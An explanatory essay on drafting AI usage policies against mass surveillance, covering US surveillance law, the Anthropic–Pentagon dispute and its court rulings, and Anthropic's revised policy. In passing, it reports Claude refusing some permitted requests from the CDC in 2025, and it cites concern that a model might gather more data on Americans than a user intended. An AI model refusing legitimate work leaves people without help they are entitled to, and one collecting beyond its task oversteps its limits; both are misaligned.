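# Writing AI usage policies against mass surveillance when legal definitions are contested

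## What must a reader know about usage policies and US surveillance law?

Companies that develop large AI models set usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with the models. These policies are usually part of the contract with the customer. Several developers have promised, in their policies or elsewhere, that nobody will use their models for mass surveillance of people in the United States. A language model can cheaply read millions of messages, translate them, and combine scattered records into an account of one person's life, which once took many analysts. The promise became publicly disputed in 2026, when the Pentagon rejected a ban of this kind from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

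US law has no settled definition of "mass surveillance", and people who know the law well disagree about what the term covers. For example, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) requires US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls Section 702 a "mass surveillance authority". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, maintains that the section does not permit bulk collection, because agencies must choose every target individually. Both descriptions have some basis. The agencies do choose each target, but they had about 350,000 targets in 2025 and also collected messages from the people those targets corresponded with. A developer that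 bans "mass surveillance" without defining it has not decided which description it accepts.

### Where a developer can put a ban

A developer's most visible restrictions are in its published usage policy. The policy binds customers who accept the developer's terms, and violating it is a breach of contract, which is much less serious than breaking the law. The developer writes the policy alone and can usually change it without anyone else's agreement. The policy covers fewer users than its sweeping language suggests, though. If a contractor builds a search tool on a model and gives it to an intelligence agency, the policy's ban on mass surveillance binds the agency only if the contractor included the ban in its own terms.

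Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which may amend or replace the published usage policy. Such a contract binds both parties, so the developer cannot change the rules without the customer's consent. Its terms can be stricter than the policy or much looser. Under "any lawful use" language, a government customer may use the model for any purpose the law permits, so disputes about permitted uses become disputes about what the law allows. Outsiders can read the published policy but seldom see a government contract in full.

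A developer can also build the restriction into the product. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, and it can run a classifier, a second model that labels requests or outputs so that the developer can block or review them. Neither method has legal force, but both apply to whoever is using the model, whether or not that person agreed to any terms. Both work only on the content that passes through them, and a request to summarise forty emails looks much the same whether the emails come from a company's own archive or from an intelligence database. A customer that operates a model on its own closed network may also run it without the developer's classifiers, and a developer can train a separate version for government that refuses less.

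These restrictions may not match. A contract may allow a use that the published policy forbids, and a model may refuse a use that the contract allows. The contract normally determines which uses are permitted, but this does little to help an analyst whose permitted request the model refuses, or a developer whose model has already done work that the contract forbids.

### The stages of data handling

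"Surveillance" refers to a series of separate acts, and a ban can cover one but not the next. Each dispute over a surveillance clause is about one or more of the stages below.

| Stage | What happens | What a ban has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | An agency obtains data by legal order, interception or purchase | Does obtaining data count before anyone reads it? Does it matter that the target was foreign, or that the data was for sale? |
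| Storage | The agency keeps the data, often for years | Does it count to keep data about people who were never targets? |
| Search | An analyst runs a name, number or address against the database | Is a search for an American a new act of surveillance? |
| Analysis | People or software read, translate, summarise and link records | Does it count to build profiles from data the agency lawfully holds? |
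| Sharing | The agency passes results to other agencies, police or foreign partners | Does the restriction follow the results? |

Language models are useful mostly in the later stages of surveillance. An agency can obtain a suspect's email from a provider without one, but needs one to search and read the email afterwards. A clause that forbids only "collection" may therefore not cover most of the work a model would do.

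### The four main sources of law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and requires warrants to rest on probable cause, a factual basis strong enough to persuade a judge. It restrains the government but not private companies. Courts generally do not extend it to foreigners abroad who have no ties to the United States. Judges also decide what counts as a "search", so the amendment's text settles fewer surveillance questions than it might seem to.

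Congress passed FISA in 1978 to govern surveillance for foreign intelligence rather than ordinary policing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the government must usually show a special court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the account or line to be monitored. These individual orders are fairly rare. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that they covered 606 targets in 2025, including 49 U.S. persons. That term chiefly means citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it leaves out many visa holders and undocumented residents.

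Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, requires no individual court order when the target is a foreigner abroad. Parts of the programme had earlier run in secret as Stellarwind, which the Bush administration began after the attacks of September 2001, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). ODNI puts the number of Section 702 targets at 349,823 in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. A target may be a person, a group or a foreign power. The figure excludes people who only wrote to a target or heard from one, so it doesn't show how many people's messages the agencies hold.

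Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan first issued in 1981, governs intelligence activities generally, including collection abroad that FISA does not regulate. No court approves that collection in advance, and a president can amend the order without asking Congress. Unlike Section 702, the order does not exclude bulk collection, which means gathering data without first selecting whose it is. In October 2022, Executive Order 14086 added privacy safeguards for people of every nationality.

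### One Section 702 case, from certification to database

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wants the email of an overseas broker who sells the chemical ingredients of fentanyl. The broker is invented, but the drugs programme is real and the procedure is the one ODNI sets out.

Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly certify the categories of foreign intelligence they want to acquire and submit the certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court) with three sets of procedures. Targeting procedures govern whom the agencies may select. Minimization procedures govern how long they may keep data about U.S. persons, who may use it and when they may pass it on. Querying procedures govern searches. Drug trafficking became an available category only after Congress widened the definition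 of foreign intelligence in 2024, and the court turned down the first application on 20 February 2025. Under the statute, information about a foreigner need only *relate* to a foreign intelligence purpose, but information about a U.S. person must be *necessary* to one. The court wanted the NSA's and CIA's minimization and querying procedures to state that higher standard. The government amended them and won approval on 9 April. The episode illustrates the scope of the court's review. The court delayed the drug trafficking certification over the wording of the procedures, but it did not consider whether any particular target was proper.

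An analyst makes that decision, and must judge that the broker is not a U.S. person, is probably outside the United States, and is likely to have, receive or send information of the certified kind. The analyst writes down the factual grounds, then "tasks" a selector, here the broker's email address. Justice Department staff routinely review every NSA targeting decision, and the government must report any errors they find to the court and to Congress.

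The government then serves a directive on the US company that runs the broker's account, and the company hands over the messages. The company may challenge the directive before the FISA court. If it loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt. The company can only hand over what it has. The news site anoni.net notes in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) that a provider cannot decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages but can still produce account details and connection records. If the broker has been writing to a cousin in Ohio, the government also receives the cousin's messages to the broker. This is called incidental collection, and the government does not need a warrant for it. The cousin never becomes a target.

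The 2024 law also widened the class of companies that can receive a directive. The class now includes any service provider with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. That looks broad enough to cover a company that hosts a chatbot. Such a company could in principle receive a directive for its users' conversations while also selling models to the agencies that would read those conversations.

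The messages then go into classified databases in "unminimized" form, meaning that the agencies acquired them lawfully but nobody has yet determined whether they contain foreign intelligence. Four bodies can receive unminimized Section 702 data: the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center. Under the drugs certification, only the NSA and CIA may acquire it for their own operational and analytic use. Analysts may later search the databases, even for the cousin's name, if the search is reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. The central dispute in Congress is whether such a search should require a warrant. When an agency circulates a report, it normally replaces the cousin's name with "a U.S. person", but a recipient who can show a need to know may ask for the name. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, nearly twice the previous year's figure.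 ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure.

An AI model used by the agency would typically process the cousin's emails only at this point, after officials, judges and the provider have made all the decisions that brought the emails there. Very little in the text would reveal those decisions to the model or its developer.

### The court and the oversight board

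The Chief Justice designates the eleven federal district judges who sit on the FISA court. The government usually appears before the court without an opponent, though the court can appoint outside experts to argue for privacy or explain a technology. The court can terminate, modify or limit the government's use of Section 702, and it receives a report of every compliance failure the government identifies.

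The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court works mostly in secret, and its opinions tend to be published months later with passages blacked out. The current order governing Section 702 dates from March 2026. The two senior members of the Senate intelligence committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, asked the administration to publish it within 15 days. The Congressional Research Service had found no published order as of 22 June, and in early December *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described it as unpublished. A contract clause that requires compliance with the law on Section 702 therefore refers in part to a document the public cannot read.

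The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) was meant to make up for some of that secrecy. It is an independent executive-branch agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its members can examine classified material, and Nextgov credits it with a major role in exposing violations under Section 702. The board is supposed to have five members from both parties, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for six-year terms. It needs three members for a quorum.

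The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has had one member since early 2025. In January of that year, President Trump removed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was already due to leave, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. Their departures left only Beth Williams, a Republican. A federal judge held the removals unlawful in May 2025, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal. In October 2025 it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on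 Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeal appears to have still been open in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the removed members. That month, PCLOB's *Events and Press* page named no member except Williams.

Without a quorum the board cannot open or close projects. LeBlanc explained in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that Williams can make statements in her own name but cannot issue reports or guidance for the board. The staff still publishes under a policy that the board adopted in October 2024, while it had a quorum. In an April 2026 report on Section 702, the staff found the programme valuable and recent reforms effective, and warned that too few searches for Americans' data might cause the FBI to miss threats. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told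 Nextgov that the report "should not be taken seriously". That goes too far, since staff who know the programme are still a useful source on how it runs, but the objection is stronger on contested judgements. Members of opposing parties used to have to agree on such findings or publish their dissent, and nobody was in a position to dissent from this report.

### Where Section 702 stands in December 2026

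Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. The 2024 law extended it to 20 April 2026, and Congress then postponed the deadline while it argued. Democrats refused an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). This final obstacle had little to do with surveillance doctrine. McDaniel (2026), reporting for NPR, described a series of failed votes in both chambers, after which members left Washington. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026.

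Collection continued after the lapse. Under the transition rules, any order or directive already in force stays in force until it expires, and the FISA court had approved a new one-year certification in March. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that favours tighter limits on surveillance, calculates that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. Representative Jamie Raskin gave the same date just before the lapse, in remarks that Proton, a privacy software company, quoted from CBS News.

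Providers have little ground to resist directives after the statute's expiry, though some commentators expected them to. The Congressional Research Service notes that the transition rules preserve both the directives and the legal immunity of companies that obey them. In 2008, the FISA court ruled on similar language in an earlier surveillance law, finding that directives remained valid after that law expired and that the court could still enforce them. The Brennan Center, a critic of the programme, reads the law the same way and warns that a company that stopped complying would risk heavy fines.

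In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress asking it to restore the section. Two senior Democrats on intelligence matters, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Warner, are pressing for renewal before the new Congress takes office (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The timing matters because the incoming Democratic majority would be more likely to attach reforms, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Renewal would probably be added to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. More than 25 civil society groups joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation in a letter of 12 November opposing that route, arguing that it would avoid a proper debate. As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators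 had not settled whether the bill would include an extension.

It is also unclear what a renewed section would contain. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a straightforward renewal, and one House bill would extend the old text unchanged. A Senate bill would require a warrant for searches using U.S. persons' details and would narrow the class of companies that must cooperate. If a developer signs an "any lawful use" contract this winter, the same words could permit noticeably more or less by spring.

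If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to seek individual FISA orders once the certification runs out, with probable cause for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* mentions a fresh application to the FISA court as another possibility, but the Congressional Research Service's account seems to rule that out, since the power to certify lapsed with the section. In a letter of 6 June, Senators Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. It is doubtful that such an order could achieve much, because the surviving parts of FISA still require court approval for most electronic surveillance inside the United States. Any surveillance it did allow would rest on presidential authority, as surveillance under Executive Order 12333 does, with no yearly review by a court.

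## Why did the Pentagon reject such a ban, and who should set the limit?

The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's ban because it did not want suppliers to restrict military use of AI more than the law does. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic answered that the law permits more surveillance than that assurance suggests, and that AI makes the permitted surveillance far more intrusive. The two sides could therefore fail to agree on a contract even though both considered mass surveillance wrong.

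### From a $200 million agreement to a lawsuit

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed in detail and relies mainly on undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved. The Pentagon did not treat either restriction as a security problem at first. Its counterintelligence agency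 gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both were in force.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a memo instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, so a concession to Anthropic would then have been an exception to department policy.

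A US military raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January made matters worse. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* cited a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude in the raid through Palantir, a defence contractor. When an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about it, Pentagon officials took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere with operations it disliked. Anthropic disputed that interpretation. According to Lin, it is undisputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of its tools.

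At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

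On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" reported in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

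Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon and had just written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On 9 March Anthropic sued in the federal district court in San Francisco and also petitioned the D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under one of the two statutes.

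### What Judge Lin decided and what she left open

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. It argued that the refusal of the contract term was reason enough. Lin rejected this argument largely because of what the officials had written. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the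 designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions themselves had been in place for two years without complaint.

She also found the security rationale weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter future versions before delivery. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, while calling the company a threat.

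Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She held that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute before her, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. The government won on a separation-of-powers claim and on claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

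None of this obliges the Pentagon to accept a ban on mass surveillance. Lin wrote that it is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her order leaves it able to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She did not define mass surveillance or decide whether the uses Anthropic feared would be legal. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that the court also did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech in their own right. This is a concession, since Guariglia's employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Under the ruling, the government may not punish a developer for arguing publicly for a ban, but a developer's protection for insisting on the ban in a contract is much less certain.

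### The opposite result in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the outcome, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a small news site, quotes the opinion at length. On 8 April the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case proceeded, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

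Much of the difference comes from the statutes. The statute Lin interpreted concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the D.C. Circuit applied, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He accepted that Anthropic may be unable to switch Claude off remotely, but said that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

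The two courts are harder to reconcile on speech. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but found that the exclusion resulted from the company's refusal of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not from the advocacy. That view has some support, since Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February was about the term, and other suppliers who accepted it kept their business. But the majority reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by private contractors, and a wish to protect military systems explains those poorly. Perhaps the Pentagon would have dropped Anthropic over the contract alone, and the wider punishment was for the publicity.

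Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires deception. She thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat. Two outside critics share some of her concerns. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, objects to the uncertainty for other contractors.

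Under the majority's reading, a usage restriction written openly into a contract can count towards a finding that the supplier is a security risk. This makes writing any ban riskier for developers, however carefully they define its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, a suggestive but small sample. In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and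 both sides asked that court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Associated Press expected the government to fight the August ruling too. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and Lin's ruling blocks the other one.

### The last point of disagreement

The final obstacle in the negotiations was reportedly whether the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans, meaning large sets of records that an agency may already hold or be able to buy lawfully. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about analysis, and a clause that banned only collection would not have resolved the dispute.

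The public evidence for this account is mostly indirect. Lin records that Amodei and Michael exchanged draft language from December until 4 March, but does not quote the clause that divided them. Amodei's statement of 26 February is consistent with the account, since its only example of lawful surveillance is the government's purchase of records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. However, the statement is one party's description of its own concern. Hegseth's announcement the next day mentioned neither surveillance nor data, only access for "every LAWFUL purpose". Bulk analysis was probably the sticking point, but there is too little evidence to assume that the Pentagon had a particular programme in mind.

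### Elected officials or suppliers

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a programme's funding or question the officials who run it. The public has no such power over Amodei. If every AI company wrote its own list of forbidden uses, what the US military could do would vary with the model inside each system. An adversary's government would not impose such limits on itself. Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" over lawful uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The D.C. Circuit majority called the prospect of over-constrained models shutting down during important operations "deeply sobering".

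Anthropic conceded much of the principle. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it is entitled to choose its contractors. He claimed only the right to decline certain work, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Sellers ordinarily have the right to decline work. A printer who refuses to produce a government pamphlet is not making the government's decisions, because the government can use another printer. OpenAI's agreement shows that the Pentagon also had another supplier available.

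The analogy fits less well when a product is hard to replace. Hegseth allowed six months for removing Claude, and a supplier that objects after its product is embedded has more leverage than one that objects before the sale. This is a reason to settle restrictions in advance and to avoid having the developer approve uses as they arise. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Still, if Michael's account is right, the offer probably hurt Anthropic. The company may have meant to be flexible, but an officer in the middle of an operation would reasonably see the call as asking a company for permission.

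### Whether existing law is enough

The Pentagon has a fair reason to reject a contractual ban even if, as Parnell claims, mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. A clause that duplicates the law would still entitle a second party to interpret it. Anthropic could declare a breach on its own reading, even if government lawyers, and perhaps a court, had found the use lawful. A customer might therefore reject such a clause because it doesn't want its supplier to enforce the rule, even if it sincerely intends to obey it.

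The premise is the weaker part of Parnell's position because the law doesn't define "mass surveillance." A promise not to do it because it is illegal covers only what government lawyers would call mass surveillance. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "illegal surveillance of Americans" sounds simple, but that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to work out how to interpret it.

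Amodei argues that the law has fallen behind. He says the government can buy detailed records about Americans without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and for a long time people were protected in practice because combining the records took so much labour. AI removes most of that labour and can automatically assemble a "comprehensive picture of any person's life" for a very large number of people. An agency could produce something close to a file on everyone without breaking a rule at any step. "That actually isn't illegal. It was just never useful before the era of AI," Amodei told CBS News, as reported in Fortune by Ma (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*.

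"Never useful" is an exaggeration. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the government defended the practice, so it presumably saw some value in the data. But the argument requires only that AI greatly increases what an agency can learn from the same records, which is hard to deny. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil liberties group, made a similar case in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, which describes how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI tools to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

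Congress has known for years that the government buys personal data, and Amodei notes that the practice has drawn bipartisan opposition there, but Congress has not banned it. If Congress has simply been slow to act, a company that declines to exploit the gap in the law is behaving responsibly. A defender of the Pentagon could argue instead that Congress chose to leave the practice lawful, and that the company is reversing a political decision it dislikes. Congress's inaction is consistent with both readings. In Anthropic's favor, refusing to take part requires less justification than stopping others from doing so, and the company never had the power to stop anyone.

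Anthropic also gave the Pentagon a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei's emails attributed the proposed limits to how these particular models behave. A manufacturer is well placed to judge how its product behaves, and can do so without claiming to know better than elected officials. But this reason weakens as models become more reliable, while the objection to surveillance remains, because a perfectly accurate model would be better at assembling the files Amodei warned about. A developer whose real concern is civil liberties should therefore not base its ban on the model's defects.

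### Grey areas and case-by-case approval

A senior administration official told Axios that there was "considerable gray area" around Anthropic's restrictions, and that it would be unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with the company. The official was right about the gray area. Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that any mass data collection that someone asks an AI to examine is mass surveillance "by simple definition". A ban based on that definition would rule out much of the foreign intelligence work that Anthropic says it supports, so the company must mean something narrower. Asaro offered two explanations for the official's complaint. Surveillance may be impossible to define in the age of AI, or the Pentagon may want to do what the restrictions forbid without admitting it. There isn't enough public information to tell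 which explanation is correct.

"Any lawful use" has grey areas too, as the disputes over Section 702 show. Under Anthropic's clause, the customer and the developer would argue over an uncertain case. Under the Pentagon's, the government's own lawyers would usually resolve it, often without anyone outside the government knowing that the question had arisen. Because "lawful" is at least as vague as the ban, vagueness is a better reason to draft the ban more precisely than to replace it.

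The complaint about individual approvals is stronger. The Pentagon works through many contractors, and each would need to know whether a planned use crossed the line. An uncertain contractor would tend to avoid the use or wait for an answer. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this point when it held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. A smaller version of the problem arose in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. But a public health agency can usually wait for a fix more easily than a military unit can.

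Anthropic answered that its two exceptions were too narrow to cause such trouble. Amodei told CBS that the company accepted 98 or 99 per cent of the military's uses and knew of no user who had run into the limits. The percentage is an interested party's estimate. The lack of known conflicts is also weak evidence, because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude and so might not know if users had crossed the limits.

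A fixed prohibition avoids most of the burden of individual approvals, as long as an ordinary contracting officer can apply it without calling the developer. "No mass surveillance of Americans" does not meet that standard. A rule that names specific data and operations might, but it would also be easier to evade.

### Leaving the rule to Congress

Some of Anthropic's supporters think neither the company nor the agency should have the final say, and its chief executive, Amodei, agrees to a degree. Guariglia argues that Congress should set the limits on government surveillance rather than leave them to private contract talks. Amodei told CBS that having a private company decide these questions was not tenable in the long term, and that Congress would have to act, though it moves slowly.

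A statute, unlike a usage policy, would bind the government whichever model it used, including one it had built itself. Anthropic's refusal bound only Anthropic, and the Pentagon had a replacement the same day. A statute would also meet the Pentagon's objection about accountability, since elected representatives would have made the rule. It could give courts or inspectors access to classified records that no supplier will see. People who object to the rule would also know whom to vote against, unlike people who object to a clause in an unpublished contract.

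Legislation would not remove the problem of defining terms, however. FISA's wording is still in dispute after nearly fifty years, and the same agencies and the same court would interpret a ban on "AI-enabled mass surveillance". Lawmakers could also write a weaker rule than Anthropic's, or expressly authorise the practices that worry it. Someone who favours leaving the decision to Congress has to accept that possibility, or else they only support a ban and would prefer that Congress enact it.

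The timing is also difficult because Congress has yet to renew Section 702, and the renewal bills mainly concern communications that agencies obtain from service providers. The Senate bill's warrant requirement would not by itself cover location records bought from a broker, the kind of data Amodei singled out. To address his concern, a law would have to regulate what agencies may do with information they already lawfully possess, whereas much of US surveillance law concentrates on how they obtain it.

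Congress could sooner settle the smaller question of whether the government may exclude a supplier as a security risk for openly refusing certain uses. The D.C. Circuit majority and Henderson disagreed about what the 2018 law means on this point, and an amendment of a sentence or two would resolve it. If the amendment barred such exclusions, the Pentagon could still buy elsewhere. Developers who offered restrictive terms could lose a contract, but they would not risk a designation that drives away other customers.

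## What do current policies and contracts prohibit?

Until Congress sets a limit, the only restrictions beyond existing law are those that developers and their customers have put in writing. Anthropic's published policy forbids customers from tracking people without their consent, even where the law allows it. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon forbids "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", but the same sentence refers to existing law, and lawyers disagree about whether it prohibits anything that was already legal. Neither published text defines surveillance.

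### Anthropic's ban on tracking without consent

Anthropic revises its usage policy every year, and the current version took effect on 12 November 2026. The changes to the surveillance section are larger than Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) implies by presenting most of the revisions as clarifications of existing rules.

Anthropic's 2025 policy barred customers from tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. The current *Usage Policy* lists location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications and associations, and it covers both people and their property. The ban applies to live and continuing monitoring, and to tracking "through analysis of previously collected data".

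The phrase about previously collected data is the most important addition. Under the 2025 wording, an agency could have argued that searching emails it had stored two years earlier was research rather than tracking. That argument is now much harder to make. The ban also covers analysis, the stage where a language model is most useful. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, advises German-speaking product teams that going through old logs or chat histories to follow particular people now breaks the rule just as live tracking does.

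Cornelißen also suggests that a product feature for analysing employees' messages needs either consent or some other legal basis. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it does not accept another legal basis in place of consent. An employer could therefore comply with privacy law and still breach Anthropic's terms. The police could also do so, since a warrant may make it lawful to follow a suspect's phone, but the suspect has not consented, and the policy expressly includes "monitoring in law enforcement investigations".

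Anthropic attributes some of the new wording to misuse it saw over the previous year. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), officials used Claude to query government surveillance databases and to automate daily intelligence reports. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Such a platform might never use Claude once it was running, so a policy that banned only tracking might not have covered its builder. The new policy forbids customers from building or improving tools designed for the kinds of surveillance it prohibits. The surveillance section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) had no such general rule.

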